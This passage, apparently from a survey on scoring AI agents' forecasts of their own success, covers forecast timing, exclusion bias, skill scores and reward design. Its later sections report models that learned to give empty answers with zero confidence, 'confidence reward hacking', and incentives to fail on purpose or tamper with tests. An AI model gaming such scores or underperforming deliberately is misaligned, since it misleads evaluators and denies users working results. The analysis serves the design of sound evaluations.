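The simplest rule is to ask for the forecast at a fixed step, such as step 5 of a permitted 50. This requires no extra work and prevents anyone from choosing a moment that makes the forecasts look good. But tasks progress at different speeds. In Lin's HotpotQA runs, 44 of 300 had ended before step 3, while others had barely begun.

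Asking for a forecast at a triggering event, such as the first passing test, adapts the timing to the pace of each run, but it can distort the results. In the earlier example, 40% of patches are good, and the agent's own tests pass 90% of the good patches and 50% of the bad ones. If the evaluator scores the last forecast before a passing test, a truthful agent will have said 40%, yet 55% of those runs succeed. The agent looks too cautious only because the evaluator used a later event to choose the forecast. Asking right after the first pass avoids this, because the history at that step already includes the pass. Runs that never pass a test then need a forecast at some fixed later step, or they will be left out of the results, and most of them are failures. An agent that writes its own tests also has some control over when the first pass happens.

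The evaluator could instead have a reference forecaster read each history and set aside those where it gives a chance of success near 0 or 1. This takes little compute, but it is only as accurate as the reference forecaster. Kaddour's Gemini forecaster gave an average advance forecast of 99%, so this method would have set aside nearly every task as settled at the start, although 78% of the runs failed.

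Continuing the run many times from the saved history estimates the true chance of success directly, but it takes a lot of compute. For large tests, Raghu and colleagues suggest doing this for only a sample of histories, then training a separate model on the results to estimate the chance for the rest. That model must not be the forecaster under test.

### Twenty continuations from one history

Suppose the evaluator saves a bug fix at step 10 and continues it from there 20 times. If 14 continuations end in a working patch, the estimated chance of success is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. The evaluator excludes a history if its estimate is above 0.9 or below 0.1, which with 20 continuations means 0, 1, 19 or 20 successes.

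Sampling error makes the rule unreliable near its limits:

| True chance at the saved step | Probability that the rule excludes the history |
|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.01% |
| 70% or 30% | 0.8% |
| 80% or 20% | 7% |
| 90% or 10% | 39% |
| 95% or 5% | 74% |
| 99% or 1% | 98% |

So about a quarter of the histories with a 95% chance of success stay in by luck, compared with only 3% if there were 100 continuations. Fewer continuations make the problem worse. The rule would exclude the two thirds of Raghu's resumed HotpotQA runs that never succeeded in up to ten continuations, but a history with a true 20% chance of success would also fail all ten 11% of the time.

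Running the continuations can take a prohibitive amount of agent time. Halfway through a run, each continuation takes about half as long as a full run, so 20 of them take as long as ten full runs. For the engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, which take 4 to 18 hours, that would be 40 to 180 hours of agent time for one history.

The evaluator doesn't always need to run all 20 continuations. After two successes and two failures, the history will be kept regardless of the remaining results, so the evaluator can stop. For a history with a 50% chance of success, this takes 5.5 continuations on average. Stopping early doesn't change the decision, but it makes the share of successes a biased estimate of the true chance.

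Running all 20 continuations also lets an evaluator directly estimate the forecast's error for one history, which a single outcome can't do. If the agent forecast 90% and 14 of the 20 continuations succeeded, the squared gap between the forecast and the success rate is 0.040. Sampling error accounts for about 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 = 0.011 of that, leaving an estimated squared error of 0.029.

### Excluding by history, never by outcome

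Let $K = 1$ if the evaluator keeps a history. If that decision depends only on the history, and on random draws unconnected with how the original run goes on, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid h_t, K=1) = P(Y=1 \mid h_t) = q_t$$

A truthful forecast therefore remains truthful among the kept runs, however strict the rule.

A rule that uses the outcome breaks this equality. Suppose 100 runs each have a 30% chance of success, and 30 succeed. The evaluator then drops half of the 70 failures because they "had obviously gone wrong early". Of the remaining 65 runs, 30 succeeded, or 46%. The correct forecast of 30% therefore looks 16 points too low, and an agent that said 46% looks perfectly calibrated.

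The 20 continuations must all be new runs. If the evaluator counts the original run as one of them, its outcome affects which histories are kept. A history with exactly one success among the other 19 runs would be kept only if the original run succeeded. Among kept histories with a true 5% chance of success, about 12% of the original runs would then be successes.

The evaluator also should not use the agent's own forecast to decide which forecasts to exclude. If the evaluator dropped every forecast above 90%, an agent could say 95% on any task without being penalized when it failed.

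Evaluators should score excluded histories separately, because noticing that a run is lost is a useful skill. After stage 3 of the four-stage task, the surviving runs have a 0.8 chance of success and the failed ones have none, so the rule keeps only the survivors. The truthful agent's Brier score on the survivors is 0.16 and its AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.082 and 0.91 on all runs. The agent that can't see its failures also has a Brier score of 0.16 on the survivors, but on the excluded runs it scores 0.64 and the truthful agent scores 0. An evaluator who threw those runs away would conclude that the two agents were equally good.

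### Comparing forecasts made at the same moment

Even with settled histories set aside, some moments are easier than others. A skill score handles this by comparing the agent with a reference forecast. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* introduces the usual version, the Brier skill score, as the performance of one set of forecasts relative to another:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the agent}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

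A perfect forecaster gets 1, one that only matches the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. The reference has to come from the same moment as the agent's forecast. The next table shows why by comparing two references for the agent that forecasts 0.9 at the start of the four-stage task and is truthful afterwards. One is the true chance at the start, 0.41, repeated throughout. The other is the true chance given the stages passed so far.

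| Moment | Agent's Brier score | Skill against the starting forecast | Skill against a same-moment forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.482 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| After stage 1 | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0 |
| After stage 2 | 0.147 | 0.39 | 0 |
| After stage 3 | 0.082 | 0.66 | 0 |

The agent seems to become highly skilled when its forecasts are compared with the old reference, but comparing them with the current one shows that it only ever forecasts what anyone who could see the stages would.

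The meaning of a positive score also depends on the reference. If the agent beats a step counter, that shows it knows more than how long it has worked. Beating a fresh copy of the same model that reads the same history would suggest that the working agent knows something the record doesn't contain.

Evaluators should average the agent's and the reference's Brier scores across runs before dividing one by the other. If they compute the ratio run by run with a reference forecast of 40%, an error in a failed run counts 2.25 times as much as the same error in a successful one, and an agent with a true 40% chance of success would get its best expected score by reporting 23%. The ratio is also erratic when the reference is nearly perfect. For example, an agent score of 0.02 against a reference score of 0.01 gives a skill of −1. Subtracting one Brier score from the other avoids both problems.

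### Research agents that forecast their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used committed forecasts to test whether research agents can tell how their experiments will turn out. Each of six models read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. For each paper, the agent proposed five small experiments and registered an event for each, defined as a stated statistic passing a stated threshold. It then locked these registrations and, no longer able to use tools, gave the probability of each event.

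No experiment on a paper ran until every agent had committed to its forecasts. Another agent, which couldn't see the forecasts, then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the proposer had ranked last. A rerun on a new machine determined whether each event had occurred. An agent therefore couldn't move a threshold after seeing the result or run only the experiments it felt sure about. The proposer also couldn't fail on purpose to match its forecast, because a different agent did the work.

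The reference was a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five registrations and none of the proposer's literature search, code reading or reasoning. The last column below shows the score from giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of that model's events that occurred, which is known only in hindsight.

| Model | Events that occurred | Agent's Brier score | Fresh copy | Constant forecast |
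|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |

The agents scored 0.192 overall, where lower is better. A base rate taken from the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents' skill against it was 0.20. The agents beat the fresh copies by only 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The average of all six models' outside forecasts scored 0.179, better than the agents.

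The agents could forecast, but not measurably better than a reader who had done none of their research. The interval does not rule out a real advantage of about 0.02. Kanke also points out that each registration had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so the design may have given the reader the proposer's private knowledge.

The protocol lets each agent choose the event it forecasts, which makes raw scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra's score is much better than Claude Fable 5.1's partly because Astra set strict tests that usually failed, and rare events are easier to score well on. On one paper, four agents tested the same idea. Three set the threshold at 5 percentage points and their events occurred, while the fourth set it at 8 and its event didn't, although reviewers read all four results as support for the idea.

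The two Claude models stated lower probabilities than the rates at which the events they forecast occurred, while the other four models stated higher ones. These forecasts were about the result of an experiment that another agent carried out, so they don't contradict the finding that coding agents were overconfident about their own patches.

### Sealed forecasts on prediction markets

*Foresight Arena* uses cryptography to fix the forecasts, so that nobody has to trust the organizer. Before the deadline, an agent publishes a hash, a short code computed from its forecasts and a secret random number. Changing a forecast would change the hash. Without the random number, a rival could find a single forecast by trying all 10,001 values the system allows. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts and the number, and a program on a public blockchain checks them against the hash.

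The main measure, Alpha, is a same-moment skill score calculated by subtracting the agent's Brier score from that of the market price at the deadline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that it splits into the agent's advantages in resolution and calibration. Prices on busy markets are already fairly well calibrated, so an agent has to gain mostly by separating likely events from unlikely ones better than traders do.

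The locked forecasts prevent later editing and copying from rivals. They leave several other things open:

- Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for an agent that commits and never reveals. Suppose the price is 50% at the deadline and an agent with no information commits to 60%. If the true chance then moves to 70%, its expected Alpha is +0.03, and if it moves to 30%, −0.05. An agent that reveals only after favorable moves would seem to beat the market. The commitments are public, though, so an observer can count the missing reveals.
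- Scoring leaves out markets that haven't resolved yet. If a question can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at its end date, early scoring keeps the "yes" outcomes, which is exclusion by outcome.
- Anyone can register an agent. If a developer ran 20 agents with no true edge and independent errors, the best of them would show an Alpha of about +0.007 after 50 rounds by chance, more than the +0.005 of the best agent in the published simulation.

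All of the paper's results come from that simulation. Its agents are named after real models, but the results don't measure how those models perform. Even in the simulation, none of the three agents that beat the market did so by a statistically significant margin after about 350 forecasts. Detecting an edge of 0.01 would take about 1,400 forecasts.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a later version might score only markets where the agent clearly disagrees with the price. This would focus the test on informative cases, but an agent could then keep a market out of its record by forecasting close to the price. A rule based on the price alone, such as leaving out markets above 90% or below 10%, would remove nearly settled questions without letting the agent choose which markets count.

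### Time rules on human forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites faced these problems long before AI agents did. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced scores averaged over time to reward players for being right early rather than for "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It mentions the drawback that a last-minute forecast then has very little effect.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on day 1, forecasts 40% on day 2 and 70% on day 3, keeps the 70% on day 4, and forecasts 80% on day 5. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. A forecast of 50% would also score 0, so making no forecast counts the same as forecasting 50%. On this scale a truthful forecast never has an expected score below 0, so a well-calibrated forecaster can start early without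 lowering their expected score. The site's other main score, the Peer score, compares forecasters with each other, so someone who expects to do worse than the rest is better off not forecasting.

If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as 0. Without this rule, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% on a question such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030, because an early end can only mean "yes". Leaving an agent's remaining weight unused when its run ends early is the same remedy.

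Many questions also begin with a hidden period, during which forecasters can't see the crowd's forecast. Metaculus added it to stop people from earning good scores by copying. A person's coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which they have a standing forecast, and in some tournaments half or all of it comes from the hidden period.

Forecasters can also make themselves look good by choosing which questions to answer. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, every winner had answered between 30 and 40. If someone has answered fewer than 40, the site now adds imaginary questions with a score of 0 to bring the total to 40.

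Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores and carries each forecast forward until the person changes it. It doesn't score the days before the first forecast, so someone who joins a 100-day question on its last day is scored only on that day, when the outcome is usually easier to predict. If a question closes early only when the event happens, the average also rewards overstating the event's probability, as do weights based on a run's actual length.

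All but the last row of this table describe Metaculus.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the question's whole planned life | Winning with a last-minute forecast | Days when the answer is nearly certain still count |
| Score of 0 before the first forecast | Dropping the hard early days | Silence by those who expect to score below 0 |
| Score of 0 after an early resolution | Gaming questions that can end early only one way | Good forecasts on such questions earn small scores |
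| Hidden period | Copying the crowd at the start | Copying once the period ends |
| Scores of 0 added up to 40 questions | Leading the ranking after a few lucky answers | Choosing questions where others are likely to be wrong |
| Good Judgment Open's average over active days | Abandoning an outdated forecast without cost | Late entry, and weights that depend on the outcome |

Forecasters can also manipulate scores that are relative to other people. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the same questions, which makes the real account look better. A benchmark that ranked AI agents against each other would have the same problem, but scoring them against a fixed reference forecast would avoid it.

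Metaculus also offers a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one set time, normally when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. Of its scoring rules, this comes closest to scoring a committed forecast. Metaculus says it generally prefers to average scores over time because it wants people to keep updating, but that averaging can lower the score of someone with good judgment who forgets to update. It has considered a ranking based only on forecasts standing when the crowd's forecast is revealed, or a tenth of the way through a question's life. An evaluator of agents can ask for an answer at every checkpoint, so forgetting is less of a problem and scoring only one early forecast is easier to defend.

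### Noisy early forecasts and competent agents

Scoring an early forecast may understate how well an agent can judge its own work. Before opening the repository, the agent may have little information beyond its usual success rate, so its skill score will be close to zero even if it would judge the finished patch very well. It may also give a different number each time it is asked.

The evaluator can easily reduce part of that noise by asking several copies the same question at the same moment and averaging their answers. Averaging reduces random variation but not errors that the copies share. In one experiment by Ning and colleagues, a model forecast how a change would affect a program that predicts chemical toxicity. Adding an explanation made the forecasts more consistent but barely more accurate. The average difference between two answers to the same question fell from 0.0100 to 0.0036,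 while the average error fell only from 0.0206 to 0.0204.

A lack of information limits early forecasts, and a low early score correctly reflects that limit for a user who must decide at that moment. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that earliness is part of a forecast's quality, so predicting an industry's yearly sales to within 1% is worth more 365 days before the figure is published than five days before. But an agent that judges well only at the end can still help a user decide which patches to check, and publishing only the early score would hide that.

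The evaluator can publish both scores from the same runs, each next to the score of a reference forecast made at the same point in the task. For the agent that says 0.9 at the start of the four-stage task, the opening forecast would score 0.482 and the reference 0.242, while after stage 3 both would score 0.082. A user deciding whether to hand over a task would see that the opening forecast is less accurate than the reference, and a user deciding whether to let a run continue would see that the later forecast is as good as the reference.

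## Agents that can choose their moment or change the outcome

A developer may train an agent on its forecasting score, or keep the version that scores best. The agent can then end up scoring well without foresight, by answering only when the outcome is already clear or by causing the outcome it forecast.

An agent can end up doing this without planning to. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes three ways a flawed scoring rule can distort human forecasts. Some people exploit the rule knowingly, some happen to forecast in the way it favors and rise to the top, and others learn to forecast that way by treating their scores as feedback. The second and third would work just as well on an agent that has never seen the rule.

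### Speaking only when sure

Suppose an agent in the four-stage task gives no forecast while a run's outcome is still uncertain, says 0% once the run has failed, and says 100% once it has passed the last stage. If the evaluator scores only the forecasts the agent gives, the agent's Brier score and ECE are both 0 and its AUROC is 1, even though it answered only 41% of the questions.

The table shows how its average Brier score over the five moments depends on what the evaluator does with silence.

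| Treatment of silence | Always answers truthfully | Answers only when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.134 | 0 |
| Count it as a forecast of 41%, the base rate | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Count it as a forecast of 50% | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Give it the worst possible score, 1 | 0.134 | 0.590 |

A default prevents a truthful agent from gaining by staying silent, as it does with a committed forecast, but here the default has to apply at every checkpoint. If only one forecast per run counts and the agent chooses when to make it, the agent can still wait until the end and score 0.

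Adding up penalties instead of averaging them discourages early forecasts. Even a truthful forecaster expects a penalty of $q(1-q)$ for each forecast it makes before the outcome is certain. If there is no penalty for staying silent, its best policy is never to give a forecast before then.

Hathidara made forecasts effectively compulsory during training. A missing or unreadable forecast counted as 50% and lost the bonus for correct format, so an agent did better by writing "50" than by writing nothing. Forecasts can also be missing because of formatting errors rather than strategy. On the recorded WebShop runs, the untrained agent wrote its confidence in the required format in only 8% of samples, and calibration training raised this to 100%. A score that skipped missing or unreadable forecasts would have left out most of the untrained agent's record.

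### Failing on purpose

The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that nobody involved can influence the predicted event, just as a weather forecaster can't make it rain. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption openly. An agent that forecasts its own success doesn't meet the assumption, because it then does the work and can influence the outcome.

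Suppose an agent is rewarded only for a low Brier score, and its best attempt at a bug fix has a 60% chance of success. If it forecasts 60% and does its best, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it forecasts 0% and leaves the bug alone, its penalty is 0. The second forecast is also accurate, because an agent that doesn't try can't succeed. An agent that does this is perfectly calibrated, so the problem shows up only in its success rate.

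The obvious remedy is to pay for success as well. Let success earn 1 and let the Brier penalty have a weight of $L$, so that an agent with forecast $c$ and outcome $Y$ receives

$$R = Y - L(c-Y)^2$$

Once the agent has committed to $c$, success earns $1-L(1-c)^2$ and failure earns $-Lc^2$. The difference is what success is worth:

$$1 - L\left[(1-c)^2 - c^2\right] = 1 - L(1-2c)$$

| Committed forecast | $L=1/3$ | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=5$ |
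|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5 |

At $L=1$, succeeding rather than failing adds $2c$ to the agent's reward, which is never negative. At $L=2$, an agent that has said 10% gets 0.6 less reward if it succeeds than if it fails. If it then finds an easy fix, it gets more reward by discarding it. A high forecast increases what the agent gains from success, including success by means the evaluator wouldn't want, such as tampering with the tests.

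An agent that chooses its forecast and its effort together has a reason to fail deliberately over a wider range of probabilities. If its best attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and it reports $q$, its expected reward is $q - Lq(1-q)$. At $L=2$ this is negative whenever $q$ is below 50%, so the agent does better by forecasting 0% and failing. An agent that has already committed to an honest forecast of 40% would still gain 0.6 by succeeding rather than failing. Asking for the forecast before the agent chooses its effort therefore shrinks the range in which failing is better from below 50% to below 25%, but only if the agent wasn't already planning to fail when it answered.

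### Penalties at every step

A weight that is safe for one forecast can be unsafe for many. If an agent makes $n$ forecasts in a run, each with its own penalty of weight $L$, and their average is $\bar c$, success is worth

$$1 - nL(1-2\bar c)$$

With 30 forecasts averaging 40% and $L=1$, success is worth 5 less than failure. The agent also can't revise its early low forecasts, so it has reason to abandon a run that starts badly and then recovers.

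The total weight of the penalties therefore can't exceed 1. The weights in the Trajectory Proper Score of Raghu and colleagues meet this limit. As long as these weights don't depend on the run's actual length, success is worth twice the weighted average forecast, as with a single forecast at $L=1$.

The agent can still adjust its later forecasts, but it doesn't gain by giving up. Suppose a share $B$ of the weight is on later forecasts and the true chance of success is $q$. Giving up saves at most $Bq(1-q)$ in future penalties and forfeits at least $Bq$.

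Hathidara's live training kept the balance differently, by pairing each step's Brier reward with a reward for the outcome. In the simplest version, both rewards had a weight of 1, regardless of the run's length. The training didn't lower the agent's success rate.

### Rewarding success and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) worked out when a combined reward is safe in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it, discuss its doubts and then state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score in both cases.

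They prove that for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. They also prove that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average. At $L=1$, for example, an answer with chance $q$ of being right and stated confidence $q$ earns $q - q(1-q) = q^2$ on average, which increases with $q$.

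The result extends to other proper scores. Let $S(c,1)$ and $S(c,0)$ be the penalties for a forecast $c$ after success and failure, and let success earn $\lambda$. The model never gains from a worse answer if, for every $c$,

$$S(c,1)-S(c,0) \le \lambda$$

For the Brier score, the left side is $1-2c$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$, which grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. At a forecast of 1%, it is 4.6, so with $\lambda=1$ the agent gets 3.6 less for succeeding than for failing. A bounded score alone isn't enough, since the doubled Brier score is also bounded but requires a success reward of 2.

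Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that under the logarithmic score with a weight of $\lambda=1$, a deliberate wrong answer with confidence near zero earns a model more reward whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. They call this "confidence reward hacking". Giving the logarithmic score a smaller weight and barring extreme forecasts can remove this incentive. With a weight of about 0.19, for example, the lowest forecast that can safely be allowed is about 0.5%.

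Damani's theorem concerns confidence stated after the answer, when the model can adjust its confidence to fit the answer it has. If an agent instead commits to a forecast before starting, it can still change how it does the work. Part of the guarantee carries over, because $\lambda - [S(c,1)-S(c,0)]$ is how much more reward the agent receives for success than for failure after committing to a forecast. With the Brier score at $L=1$, this difference is never negative.

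Success may score only slightly higher than failure, though. If an agent says 5% and then finds a fix that is sure to work, using it adds only 0.10 to the agent's score. If the agent could restate its confidence, it would gain about 1.

This matters if effort has a cost, which the theorem leaves out. Suppose trying costs the agent 0.4, perhaps because the developer charges for computing time, and raises its chance of success from 0 to 60%. If the developer rewards only success, the agent gains 0.2 on average by trying. With the Brier penalty at $L=1$, trying and forecasting honestly earns 0.36 on average, which is less than the 0.4 cost, so the agent does better to forecast 0% and do nothing.

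A smaller penalty restores the incentive to try. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, tests $L=1/3$. With that penalty, trying would gain 0.12 in the example, but the agent would have less reason to state its confidence accurately. The paper also proposes a reward that is at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one, whatever the stated confidence.

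At $L=1$, the combined reward also equals a weighted average of scores from quizzes that allow silence, a result that Tan and colleagues prove in a more general form. In each quiz, silence earns 0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering has a higher expected score than silence only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Giving a forecast $c$ is like answering the quizzes with $t$ below $c$ and staying silent in the rest. With weight $2(1-t)$ over all thresholds, the average scores are $2c-c^2$ for success and $-c^2$ for failure, which match the combined reward.

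We can therefore infer the agent's choice at every threshold from a stated probability, but at only one threshold from "I don't know". Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". When they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the combined reward.

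### What models did under these rewards

Models have learned during training to give up. Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on a version of HotpotQA and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score and ECE were both perfect. AUROC could not be computed because there were no correct answers.

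Tan and colleagues found the same collapse in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and also tested the doubled penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HotpotQA-Modified removes two of the source passages for each question, and the other two new datasets contain mathematics problems.

| Questions | Success reward only | With Brier, $L=1$ | With Brier, $L=2$ | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
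| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is what we would expect from the incentive. Some of the models trained on unsafe rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

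The incentive only partly predicts when the model gives up. Giving up earns more reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50%. The model was right on only about a third of BigMath's hard questions, yet doubling the penalty had no visible effect there. On DeepMath it gave up completely, even though it must have had a better than even chance on some of the easy questions, so training made it give up more often than the reward favored.

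Results with the logarithmic score varied just as much between tasks in Damani's experiments. In a guessing game with five options, the prompt allowed the model to answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic score did this almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34% of the time. On the HotpotQA questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score still had an accuracy of 59.5%.

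Damani and colleagues also prevented the collapse without rewarding correct answers, by applying the Brier reward only to the part of the output that discussed and stated the model's confidence. Training therefore put no direct pressure on the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62%, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the combined reward.

In all these cases, the model answered a single question and then gave its confidence. The cases show that training can produce the "give up and say 0" policy, but none of them involved an agent forecasting failure and then spoiling a long task to match, which unsafe rewards would also permit.

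### Forecasts that influence events

A forecast that affects what it predicts is called performative. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases. If officials act whenever the forecast is above 50%, and acting always works, no probability can be right.

An agent's forecast can change the outcome without any sabotage, because a user may act on it. Suppose a user gives more time to runs with high forecasts, so that the true chance of success is 10% plus 0.6 times the forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). If the agent forecasts 0%, it gets little time and succeeds 10% of the time, but its expected score improves to 0.10, so the Brier score rewards a false forecast that makes success less likely.

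*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't the one the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. This is impossible with three or more outcomes, so it is harder to keep forecasts of a grade accurate than forecasts of success. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

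Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of success with 20 steps and the chance with 50. This makes the user's reaction part of the question. Ordinary scoring rules can still fail, because the agent may steer the user towards whichever option is easier to predict. The evaluator also can't usefully condition the question on the agent's effort, because that effort can't be observed directly.

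Their other remedy is to score a forecast $c$ by an estimate of its squared distance from the true chance of success $q$. This is practical with agents because an evaluator can run the same task twice. If two independent runs after the same forecast have outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, then $(c-Y_1)(c-Y_2)$ equals $(c-q)^2$ on average. Every accurate forecast has an expected score of zero, whether the true chance is 0% or 60%, so an agent no longer gains anything by planning to fail.

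An agent can still get more reward by moving its success rate toward a forecast it has already committed to. Suppose its reward is its success rate minus this penalty, and it has forecast a 10% chance of success but could now succeed every time. Its best policy is to succeed in only 60% of runs.

A simpler approach is to hide the forecast from both the user and the working agent, and to leave it out of the working agent's reward. Hiding it isn't enough on its own, because if training rewards a forecasting copy and a working copy when the forecast matches the outcome, the first can learn to say 0% and the second to do nothing, even if they never communicate.

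### Does asking change the work?

Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed could affect its run even if no reward depends on the answer. An agent that has just written "90%" might check its patch less carefully, and one that has written "20%" might give up sooner. The same possibility arose with forecasts of running time in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's AgentTime experiments.

In the first study in *your agents are not time aware*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to estimate how many minutes they would need to rebuild a program before rebuilding it in the same turn. The paper explains that forecasting in the same turn could change how long an agent works, so later studies put the forecast and the work in separate sessions. The later studies also used different models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore say that the studies "do not isolate the effect"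 of where the question appears.

The first study counts against a strong version of the worry, that agents work to make their own forecasts come true, though the models got no reward for accurate forecasts. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and worked for 17.5, and only 1% of its forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. Opus 4.8 came that close on 64% of its forecasts, but it forecast around an hour and a half for most tasks, and its runs happened to average 85 minutes.

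Agents can take about as long as a user asks them to. In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested duration by a factor of only 1.18, but when no duration was requested, its forecasts of how long it would work missed by a factor of 2.9. It sometimes waited to fill the requested time, putting itself to sleep in 14 of 158 reviewed runs after it appeared to have finished. Claude Fable 5.1 had its answer to one science question after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

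These agents were following an instruction, not gaming a forecasting score, but their behavior shows that some agents could make a runtime forecast come true by finishing early and waiting. A good record on such forecasts could then reflect an agent's control over when it finishes.

An evaluator would need a separate test to learn whether asking for a *success* forecast changes the success rate. They could randomly assign runs to three groups, with the question asked in the working conversation, asked of a separate copy, or not asked. Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 runs in each group.
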